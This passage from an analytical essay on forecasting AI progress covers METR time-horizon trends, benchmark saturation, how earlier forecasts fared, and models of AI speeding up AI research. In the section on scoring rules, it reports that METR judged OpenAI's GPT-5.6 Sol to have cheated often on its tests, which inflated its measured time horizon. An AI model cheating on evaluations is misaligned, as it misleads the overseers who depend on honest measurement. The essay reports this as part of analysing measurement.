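| GPT-5, August 2025 | 214 minutes (117–480) | 195 minutes | 162 minutes |
| November 2026 | | 28 hours | 107 hours |
| November 2027 | | 150 hours | 31,000 hours |

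Both curves pass through every interval. Two years after the last data point, the slower curve gives about four working weeks and the faster one about 15 working years. The faster curve goes to infinity in August 2028. The working week that Faisal reports for November 2026 lies between the two curves, though METR's new tasks make the comparison loose.

METR found that an exponential fit the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a fixed date. METR also rejects S-shaped curves, which level off, because growth has shown no sign of slowing. But the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so a good exponential fit does little to rule out a later ceiling, and tiny changes in the data would greatly change the estimate of where that ceiling is.

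New results have not settled the matter either. In August 2025, GPT-5's time horizon at the stricter 80% success rate was only 25 minutes. A commenter on tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, called this strong evidence against the faster-than-exponential line in *AI 2027*, which projected about four hours for the end of that year. The line was too high, but the following spring METR measured Anthropic's Mythos Preview at just over three hours, so the gap was much smaller than it had looked.

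Whether progress seems to be speeding up depends on which figures one compares. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The latest figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, looks like steady acceleration compared with those estimates, but like a slight slowdown compared with METR's 89 days since 2024. Different start dates and task sets could produce either impression.

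Part of the apparent speed may also come from measuring progress by how long tasks take people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two minutes were hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed that easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a modest improvement in ability could have produced a large increase in their measured time horizons.

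*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes the broader objection that no existing measure of AI has equal units, as the Celsius scale does. A gain of five points on an index might be a small step in capability or a large one. If so, "AI capability is growing exponentially" is a claim about a particular scale. The same models can produce a straight line on Epoch's index and an exponential on METR's chart. Forecasters can still predict either measure, but the shape of the curve is weak evidence about whether capability itself is accelerating.

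### When the tests run out

A benchmark saturates when the best models solve nearly all of it, after which its scores no longer separate them. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and that some scores are inflated because test questions have leaked into training data. A forecaster who extends a trend in benchmark scores may have no test left to check the forecast against.

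METR designed its measure to link tests of very different difficulty, but by early 2026 it was running out of hard tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in the January suite were meant to take people 16 hours or more, and METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. People had been timed on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR relied on estimates for the rest. Cotra notes that Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon of about 12 hours had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

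Scoring rules can matter even more. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR judged the model to have cheated often on the tests. The model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

The trend is less sensitive to measurement error than the individual estimates are. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler allowed for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error in the completion times could shift the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every time horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time.

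But that check kept the same tasks. When METR changed the tasks in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, because time-horizon estimates went down for older models and up for newer ones. METR has to keep adding tasks as models saturate the existing ones, so a long time-horizon trend partly reflects which tasks it chose.

### Mismeasured inputs

Some forecasters extend trends in the inputs to AI instead, especially compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested a similar approach in other industries, comparing forecasts based on time with forecasts based on how much of a product the industry had made so far. Across 51 products and technologies, the two methods did about equally well, even though the production-based forecasts used actual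 figures for future production. The results were similar because total production usually grew at a steady rate.

As long as money, chips and research effort all grow steadily, plotting AI progress against time gives much the same trend as plotting it against compute, and neither plot can show which input is responsible. Forecasts based on the two trends will differ only when one input speeds up or stalls.

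*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives a reason to doubt the compute figures. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Public estimates have typically been too high. He also wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get more from the same compute, has been the main source of capability growth in recent years. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that because Kaplan wrote "most", Anthropic's largest models could have used more.

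Suppose models have improved as much as they would have if compute had grown 100-fold with no change in methods. If compute actually grew 20-fold, better methods account for the remaining factor of five. If it grew only fivefold, they account for a factor of 20. Both accounts fit the past equally well, but if companies ran short of chips or electricity, progress would slow less under the second, unless developing better methods also depends on large experiments. It may well, since Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

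The most regular trends also leave out part of what people want to forecast. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and Kaplan says it can be used to forecast how strong the model will be at that point. But it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from feedback to do things like write code and solve scientific problems. So even an exactly right forecast of loss could miss a large improvement in coding.

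### From the measure to the world

Even an accurate forecast of a time horizon is limited evidence of how much of a job AI can do. METR's tasks come with clear instructions, and a computer can check most of the answers. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire with little background could do in two hours, which is less than an experienced employee could do on a familiar project. An eight-hour time horizon therefore does not mean that AI can do a day of someone's job. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the time horizons varied widely between fields.

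The November update included tasks that call for more judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so progress on checkable tasks may overstate progress on other tasks.

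In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) compares time horizons at an 80% success rate, which other forecasters had inferred from Epoch's index, with internal data on how AI performed on real work at OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the inferred figures were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

The title goes too far. METR's chart can be accurate for METR's tasks and still be a poor guide to research at OpenAI, and Naam's own figures depend on Epoch's index, which adds another source of error. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible, as critics told Naam. But the gap is large enough to show that a forecast about real work needs to cover both how the measure will change and how it relates to the work.

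A constant gap would do little harm, since a forecaster could divide by 33. Naam finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal time horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Four months is a very short record for estimating a slope. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, error in the estimated slope would account for three-quarters of the expected squared error in a forecast one year ahead.

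## How short-term AI forecasts have fared

According to Premise 2, near-term AI progress follows measurable trends. Many forecasts from the early 2020s have now come due, so we can check how much those trends helped. Most forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. They were fairly close on numbers with a clear recent trend, but did much worse on events that no trend indicated.

### The 2022 tournament

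From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats, and tried to persuade one another over four stages. The organisers also wanted to know whether people who did well on short-run questions differed from the others in their views about long-run risks such as human extinction.

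The first 38 of the 172 questions have resolved. Four of them concerned AI tests, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probability that each group gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
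| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all of them would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. But faster-than-expected progress in language models would raise scores on every test at once, so the table may reflect one large mistake about the pace of progress rather than four separate ones.

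The same people were too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. An analysis hosted by Open Philanthropy found a similar split in an earlier Metaculus tournament on AI, where forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. General caution about technology would not explain this mix of underestimates and overestimates.

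Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no sign that it beat the trend rule. The choice of questions favoured the simple rules, since many concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. Still, the result supports premise 2, because it suggests that most of the useful information was in the trend and that forecasters' own judgment added little.

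Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with views about long-run risk, so the tournament's results so far are little help in deciding whose long-run forecasts to trust.

### One-year forecasts for 2025

A later survey went better. Around the start of 2025, 421 people told the AI Digest, a newsletter and website, where they expected various measures to stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results:

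| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
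| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

OpenAI's o3 model had raised the starting scores to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath by the time some people answered, so those two forecasts were easier than they look. Even with these higher starting scores, the median forecast was closer to the actual result than a forecast of no change on all five benchmarks.

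The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. The survey had given respondents an out-of-date starting figure, but that explains only part of the error. Many of them seem to have expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. At that rate, revenue doubles in about five months, so a forecast of half the actual figure is only about five months behind.

These forecasters were atypical. The AI Digest found most of them through its newsletter and social media, and half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Respondents who expected such machines later did about as well on the survey, so optimism does not seem to explain the group's accuracy. The results therefore do little to settle who is right about general AI.

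### Todd's scoring of 18 months

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers new questions every month and is due to continue until 2028. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025), the panel has 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Some questions resolve within months and others as late as 2040.

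The writer Benjamin Todd, who is on the panel, used several of its questions to score forecasts from the previous 18 months. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too fast. The errors look very different in size from one question to the next:

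| Forecast | Result | How early |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 | At least 5 months |
| Most forecasters: METR's 80% time horizon reaches 3 hours by the end of 2026 | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Todd: 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding benchmark, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 | More than a year |
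| Todd: 97% on FrontierMath in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 | More than three years |

Todd expected higher scores than most of the panel on both benchmarks. In August 2025 he expected a FrontierMath score of 32% at the end of 2026, lower than the AI Digest's respondents had expected for the end of 2025.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so many of his forecasts fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. If a score growing at a steady exponential rate goes from 2% to 4%, it will reach 8% over the next period of the same length, not 6%. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

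Some of his forecasts held up. He expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. His median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may have been too optimistic.

Todd's ranking of the groups is less certain than the direction of their errors. He did not score everyone on a common scale such as the Brier score, and only five of his own formal forecasts were ready to grade. Company leaders mostly made public statements without probabilities. Todd's rule of thumb is that developments they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months, which is a generous range. Accuracy also depends on the leader. Elon Musk, for example, wrote in December 2024 that it was increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025.

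### The Millennium Prize forecast

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for solving seven famous mathematics problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), a LEAP survey from August and September of that year, 277 experts estimated how likely AI was to solve another or substantially help solve one. The median expert gave about a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. The experts disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter giving at least 81% and another quarter giving 30% or less.

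It took a year. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes OpenAI's account of setting AI agents to work on all the open problems at the start of September 2026. About 88 hours later, the agents had solved the one on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Converting the proof into a form a computer could check, and checking it, took another 17 hours.

The headline forecast of a 60% chance by 2040 was not a bad one, since it is consistent with the event happening in 2026. The timing is harder to defend, because the median expert gave a 20% chance of it happening by the end of 2030. If we spread that 20% evenly over the period, the twelve months in which it happened had about a 4% chance.

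The small print makes this look slightly better. A solution counts only when the Clay Institute recognises it, which cannot happen until two years after publication, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains. To count by the end of 2030, a solution had to appear by the end of 2028, and fitting the 20% into that shorter period gives between 6% and 7% a year. (It also means that LEAP's question cannot officially resolve as "yes" before 2028.)

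Forecasts did not improve much as the date approached. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem that year at only 5%. Alexander counts AI systems among these forecasters, though such systems now match the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. The median on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035, although only 17 people had answered and the question required the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave an even later median date, about 2054, for AI solving an open problem of this kind.

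Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the Institute's interview, did better than most, putting the chance at 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. He was influenced most by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said at the start of 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to decide whether Hassabis was serious or exaggerating. The estimate was only a few months off, although a rival's system solved the problem.

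Mayland looked at scores on mathematics benchmarks but did not know how relevant they were to a problem that might take years of thought. Todd, who had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027, suspected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making new discoveries. Extrapolating benchmark scores could not settle the matter, because no data showed what FrontierMath score would be needed to solve a Millennium problem. Although this makes the case a poor test of extrapolation, it is a good test of near-term forecasting, which has to cover events like this one too.

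### Technical and political predictions

In August 2021, over a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story of how AI might develop year by year. He later founded the AI Futures Project and became lead author of *AI 2027*. He reviewed the older essay in an interview with Collier, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). The essay predicted chatbots, then models that write "notes to self" before answering, then AI agents, in roughly the right years. It also predicted that AI companies would earn back training costs of over $100 million by 2023 and that AI assistants would become common in 2026.

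Kokotajlo also expected a flood of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological camps, each with its own technology. He now thinks he was probably wrong about both, though he admits that covert propaganda would be hard to detect. Predictions about propaganda are generally harder to grade than predictions about benchmark scores, because the scores are public and nobody has a reliable count of bots.

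In *Forecasting alpha is running out* ("alpha" is an investor's term for an edge over the market), Nardo (2026) argues that people who forecast AI well did so largely by extrapolating straight lines on charts, and that this method does not help with questions such as how the public will react to an AI accident or whether the United States and China will negotiate. One of Nardo's examples is *AI 2027*. Its technical forecasts were roughly on track, but it wrongly predicted that by mid-2026 China would bring its AI labs under central control, where DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

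Independent graders partly agree. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) checked 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024. Its yearly counts add up to 19 correct, nine partly correct and seven wrong. The fully correct share fell from seven of nine in 2022 to five of ten in 2023 and seven of 16 in 2024, as we would expect from premise 1. The technical predictions seemed more accurate than the social ones, but that impression came from skimming the results, and the whole evaluation took about an hour.

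Nardo's sorting of the predictions also makes the pattern look stronger. The list of mostly technical successes includes revenue and the prediction that chatbots would talk about their feelings while companies controlled what they said. The chatbot prediction sounds at least as cultural as technical. The sorting omits a technical and industrial failure, Kokotajlo's prediction that new chip factories would ease the shortage in 2024. It also omits a partial political success. Kokotajlo foresaw the fight between the United States and China over chip exports, though he expected it in 2024 and it came in 2022.

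In February 2026, the AI Futures Project compared the 2025 predictions in its scenario *AI 2027* with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on measurable quantities at about 65% of the scenario's pace. For example, the scenario had AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. Revenue was slightly higher than predicted. The speedup AI gives to AI companies' own software research, which matters most to the plot, was well behind the prediction, mainly because the AI Futures Project had lowered its estimate of the starting speedup.

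AI Futures Project's later review, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), raised the overall figure to between 70% and 90%. Part of that rise may come from the grading, because the project dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. The project agrees that the Chinese consolidation has not happened, and names public attention to AI as its biggest error. The AI Digest's respondents also expected more public concern than there was, so people who follow AI closely seem to overestimate how much others think about it, while underestimating its capabilities.

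*AI 2027* did better on American politics. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that expected slower progress, helped with the scenario's forecasts. Its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) points out that in the scenario the Pentagon contracted directly with the leading AI company and the government threatened to use emergency production powers, both of which have since happened. In the scenario, the government also pushed out individual employees who sympathised with AI safety. In February 2026 the defence secretary instead declared the whole of Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to drop certain limits on the use of its models. That is a loose match, and FutureSearch concedes that it is hard to say how accurate a story is.

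*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), which follows 53 of the scenario's predictions, comes close to reversing Nardo's claim. It rates 27 of them as confirmed, ahead or on track, and finds that most capability predictions are running late while those about safety, security and government are early. Its main example is an Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown security flaws about a year earlier than the scenario predicted. Classifying this as a risk prediction seems questionable, since finding security flaws is plainly a capability. Counting it as one would make the reversal look much weaker.

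Nardo's distinction is therefore a tendency with many exceptions. It may be better to distinguish questions by whether they involve a number with a steady history. Revenue had such a history, unlike propaganda and Chinese industrial policy, and forecasters usually got its direction right but its speed wrong. If Nardo is also right that politics will increasingly determine what happens with AI, the difficulties in premise 4 will affect near-term forecasts too, and forecasts for the next three years could get worse even while capability stays on trend.

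### Who gets scored, and by whom

Kokotajlo's essay gets this much attention because it turned out well. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, OpenAI hired him about a year after he wrote it. Plenty of other people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and hardly anyone goes back to grade the forecasts that were wrong and forgettable. With enough authors, some would have done well by luck.

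The State of AI Report, an annual review, is a useful comparison because it grades its predictions every year, including the bad years. Since 2018 it has made 69 one-year predictions and counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. The same people choose the questions and grade the answers, so this is not a neutral sample either.

The graders also tend to come from the same circle as the forecasters. The AI Futures Project graded itself. The evaluator of *What 2026 Looks Like* changed several scores after talking to Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. Todd had argued in 2025 that general AI might arrive by 2030, and he concludes that he should have been bolder. This doesn't make their figures wrong, and all of them report embarrassing misses. But someone who thought AI was overrated might have picked other questions, such as how many businesses would make money from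 it.

The results also depend on the dates. Progress stayed on its faster trend during Todd's 18 months, so forecasters who expected a return to the slower trend were all wrong for the same reason. If progress had slowed, they would have looked like good forecasters.

### Two readings of the errors

On one reading, this record shows that people forecast even the near term poorly. The errors were mostly in the same direction, in 2022 and again in 2025 and 2026, so asking more people would have done little to cancel them out. The best human forecasters did worse than AI experts, despite having a better general record. A few months of warning did not help these forecasters with the Millennium problem.

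The other reading is that people who took the trends seriously made only limited errors. The AI Digest's median forecasts were close on most benchmarks, and events have moved at roughly 70% to 90% of the pace described in *AI 2027*, which many readers took for science fiction. In the 2022 tournament, simply extending the trend did as well as anyone.

In January 2026, Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance of managing each of five harder ones. In August, in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra judged that progress was 30% to 50% faster than expected, with mathematics furthest ahead. On a generous count, AI had managed four of the ten tasks: beating a Pokémon game, solving the hardest problem at the Mathematical Olympiad, making a simple story game and, in spirit at least, producing publishable mathematics.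 It was not close to organising a wedding. The January probabilities imply about five successes by the end of the year, so Cotra could have underestimated the pace of progress and still turn out to have given good probabilities.

The second reading seems closer to the truth for regularly measured quantities. A forecast of revenue or time horizons that is off by five or eight months is still useful for most purposes, and a forecast of no change would have been far less accurate. The second reading fails for discoveries, and for benchmarks when the forecaster extrapolates from the wrong past period. Premise 2 holds only in a narrower form. Some near-term AI trends support skilful forecasts, but forecasters have put too little probability on progress being faster than they expected.

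The obvious remedy is to shift every forecast towards faster progress, but it is hard to know how far. During 2025 the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, moved its dates for the automation of coding later because progress looked slow. Then, in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his date forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.

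## Why general AI could make past trends a poor guide

AI forecasters extend trends from a period in which people did nearly all AI research. The usual argument for premise 3 is that this will change, and that the rate of progress will then depend on how good AI already is. Two older arguments, from the philosopher Karl Popper and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, are based on limits on what anyone can know in advance.

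### How feedback changes a trend

A toy model illustrates how much the strength of the feedback affects the growth of AI capability. Suppose capability doubles in the first year, and each later doubling takes q times as long as the one before. If q is 1, every doubling takes a year and growth is exponential. If q is 1.25, research gets harder faster than AI adds to the effort, and the doublings take 1, 1.25, 1.56 years and so on. If q is 0.8, AI adds to the effort faster than research gets harder, and the doublings take 1, 0.8, 0.64 years and so on.

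The first n doublings take (1 − qⁿ)/(1 − q) years in total. Solving for n gives the number of doublings after t years, for any q other than 1:

n = ln(1 − (1 − q)t) / ln q

Capability has then grown by a factor of 2ⁿ. For example, if q = 0.8 and t = 2, then n = ln 0.6 / ln 0.8 ≈ 2.29, and capability has grown by a factor of about 4.9.

| Years | q = 1.25 | q = 1 | q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
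| 2 | 3.5 | 4 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 8 | 17 |
| 4 | 8.6 | 16 | 148 |
| 4.5 | 10 | 23 | 1,280 |

After two years, the fastest case is only 22% ahead of the exponential one, and METR's estimate of a single model's time horizon can easily be off by more than that. After four and a half years, the fastest case is more than 50 times ahead, and at five years the formula gives infinity. *From AGI to ASI* describes the same difficulty more generally. AI's contribution to research speeds up progress while the rising difficulty of research slows it, and the long-run result depends on a difference between two growth rates that is hard to measure early.

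Real data are no easier to interpret, as the two curves fitted to METR's time horizons showed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found clear acceleration in three of four measures of AI progress, but several of the eight curves it tried fitted well. The best fit was two straight lines, a steeper one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, and a flatter one for earlier models.

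The arrival of reasoning models in September 2024 broke the earlier trend in AI capabilities. Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen 14 points a year since then, while Epoch estimates a rise of only 6 points a year for models that do not reason. A forecaster who extended the slower trend for two years would have predicted a gain of 12 points, but the actual gain was about 28. People developed reasoning models without help from general AI, so trends can break without a feedback loop. If AI starts producing such new methods, these breaks could become more frequent.

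### What would make q smaller than 1

Tom Davidson, a researcher now at Forethought, has done much of the published modelling of this loop. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), written for Open Philanthropy, models the "takeoff" from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do all of them. The model's main quantity is effective compute, the amount of calculation adjusted for improvements in methods. In the model, companies spend more on training, and the extra effective compute lets AI take over more tasks. Some of the automated work goes into designing better chips and software, which raises effective compute again.

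Davidson's best guess was that doing all the tasks would require about 10,000 times as much effective compute as doing 20% of them. The model's median takeoff lasted about three years, with roughly a one-in-four chance of less than a year and a one-in-five chance of more than ten. Even under this model, the upheaval could take months or last through several elections.

Later work looks at software alone, with the number of chips fixed. It uses a quantity called r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. (Software efficiency is how much AI work a given set of chips can do.) Suppose AI does all the research, so that doubling software efficiency also doubles the speed of research. For the next doubling, total research effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and the researchers now work twice as fast, so:

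q = 2^(1/r) / 2

If r is 1, each doubling takes twice as much work as the last and AI does the work twice as fast, so the doubling time stays the same. If r is 2, each doubling takes about 1.41 times as much work as the last and 0.71 times as long. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much work and twice as long. The feedback accelerates growth only when r is above 1. The values of q in the table, 1.25 and 0.8, correspond to r values of about 0.76 and 1.5.

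Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, considered values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. In the toy model, these give values of q from 2.8 down to 0.61, with 0.89 in the middle. They also assumed that r would fall as software approached its limits. They estimated about a 60% chance that full automation of AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into less than one.

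These probabilities rest on little data. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimated the returns to research for several kinds of software. Some of the estimates were above 1, but the best records were for the chess program Stockfish, where r was about 0.8. That would make q about 1.2, and progress would slow down. Nobody knows whether research on general AI is more like research on chess programs or on the other software. The formula also assumes that AI does all of the research, which it does not do yet.

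### How much AI research AI already does

Sarma and colleagues say the leading indicator most relevant to sudden gains in capability is how much AI speeds up AI research. Only AI companies can measure this well, and some of them began publishing figures in 2026.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, counted the hours that AI agents spent running. Before June, agents ran for fewer hours in total than OpenAI's research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. A follow-up in November, which The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes, estimated how often agents completed the work that researchers gave them without anyone stepping in:

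| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

AI agents' success varied a lot with the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

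These are large changes for seven months, but they do not reveal q. The mix of tasks changed over the period, so researchers may have improved at choosing what to delegate. Hours of running time do not measure whether the output was useful, and some of the researchers interviewed complained of "AI slop". OpenAI also found that high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what agents wrote. The researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI sampled, but said that the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

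Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a different measure, the share of the company's AI research and development that AI does. Its model Claude led 26% of that work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of it from a broad instruction under human supervision, and the measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who expect general AI to be far off should revise that view if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. Anthropic's figure measures something slightly different, but another increase of the same size over the next six months would bring it close to 50%.

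The best evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

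When Anthropic's Mythos model came out ahead of the trend, Benjamin Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the result might be a fluke, or that Anthropic might have made an unusually large, one-off increase in training compute. METR's team were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But their estimates of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and the figure was only 1.4 when they included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

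Even if the 1.9 is right and AI caused most of it, that would be only one speedup, whereas a feedback loop would make every doubling shorter than the last. In the toy model with q = 1, suppose AI halves the doubling time just once, to six months, at the end of the second year. After 4.5 years, capability would be 128 times its starting level, compared with 23 times under the old trend and 1,280 times under continuing feedback. To start telling a single speedup from continuing feedback, a forecaster would need to see at least a second speedup and compare it with the first. The old trend fails in either case, so premise 3 can be true without an explosion.

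### What could slow the loop

The main reply is that research has parts that AI cannot speed up much. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with six spent writing code and four waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 4.6 weeks, a little over twice as fast. If the coding becomes instantaneous, the project still takes four weeks. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more and more of its researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. It also says that compute may become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks ease. In August, its researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since records began in January 2025, but their compute had also grown a lot.

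Much therefore depends on whether extra thinking can replace extra experiments. A million AI researchers with a fixed number of chips might design cleverer, smaller experiments, or might spend most of their time waiting for chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two models to the same data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In the basic model, compute and researchers were good substitutes, which would let the loop run. The second model allowed for the fact that experiments on the newest AI systems need more compute as the systems grow. It found that compute and researchers were complements, so a shortage of compute would hold back progress.

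The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), puts more weight on the rising difficulty of research. Bloom and colleagues give good evidence for this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects progress to speed up automatically, but it is less serious if AI companies can multiply their research workforce by 18 in a year or two by running more copies of their AI systems, an increase that took the chip industry over 40 years.

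Someone also has to check the results. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI released a large batch of mathematics from an internal model in October 2026, and the next day withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Mathematics is one of the easier subjects to check. The only convincing way to check an idea for training a better model may be to train the model, which takes chips and time.

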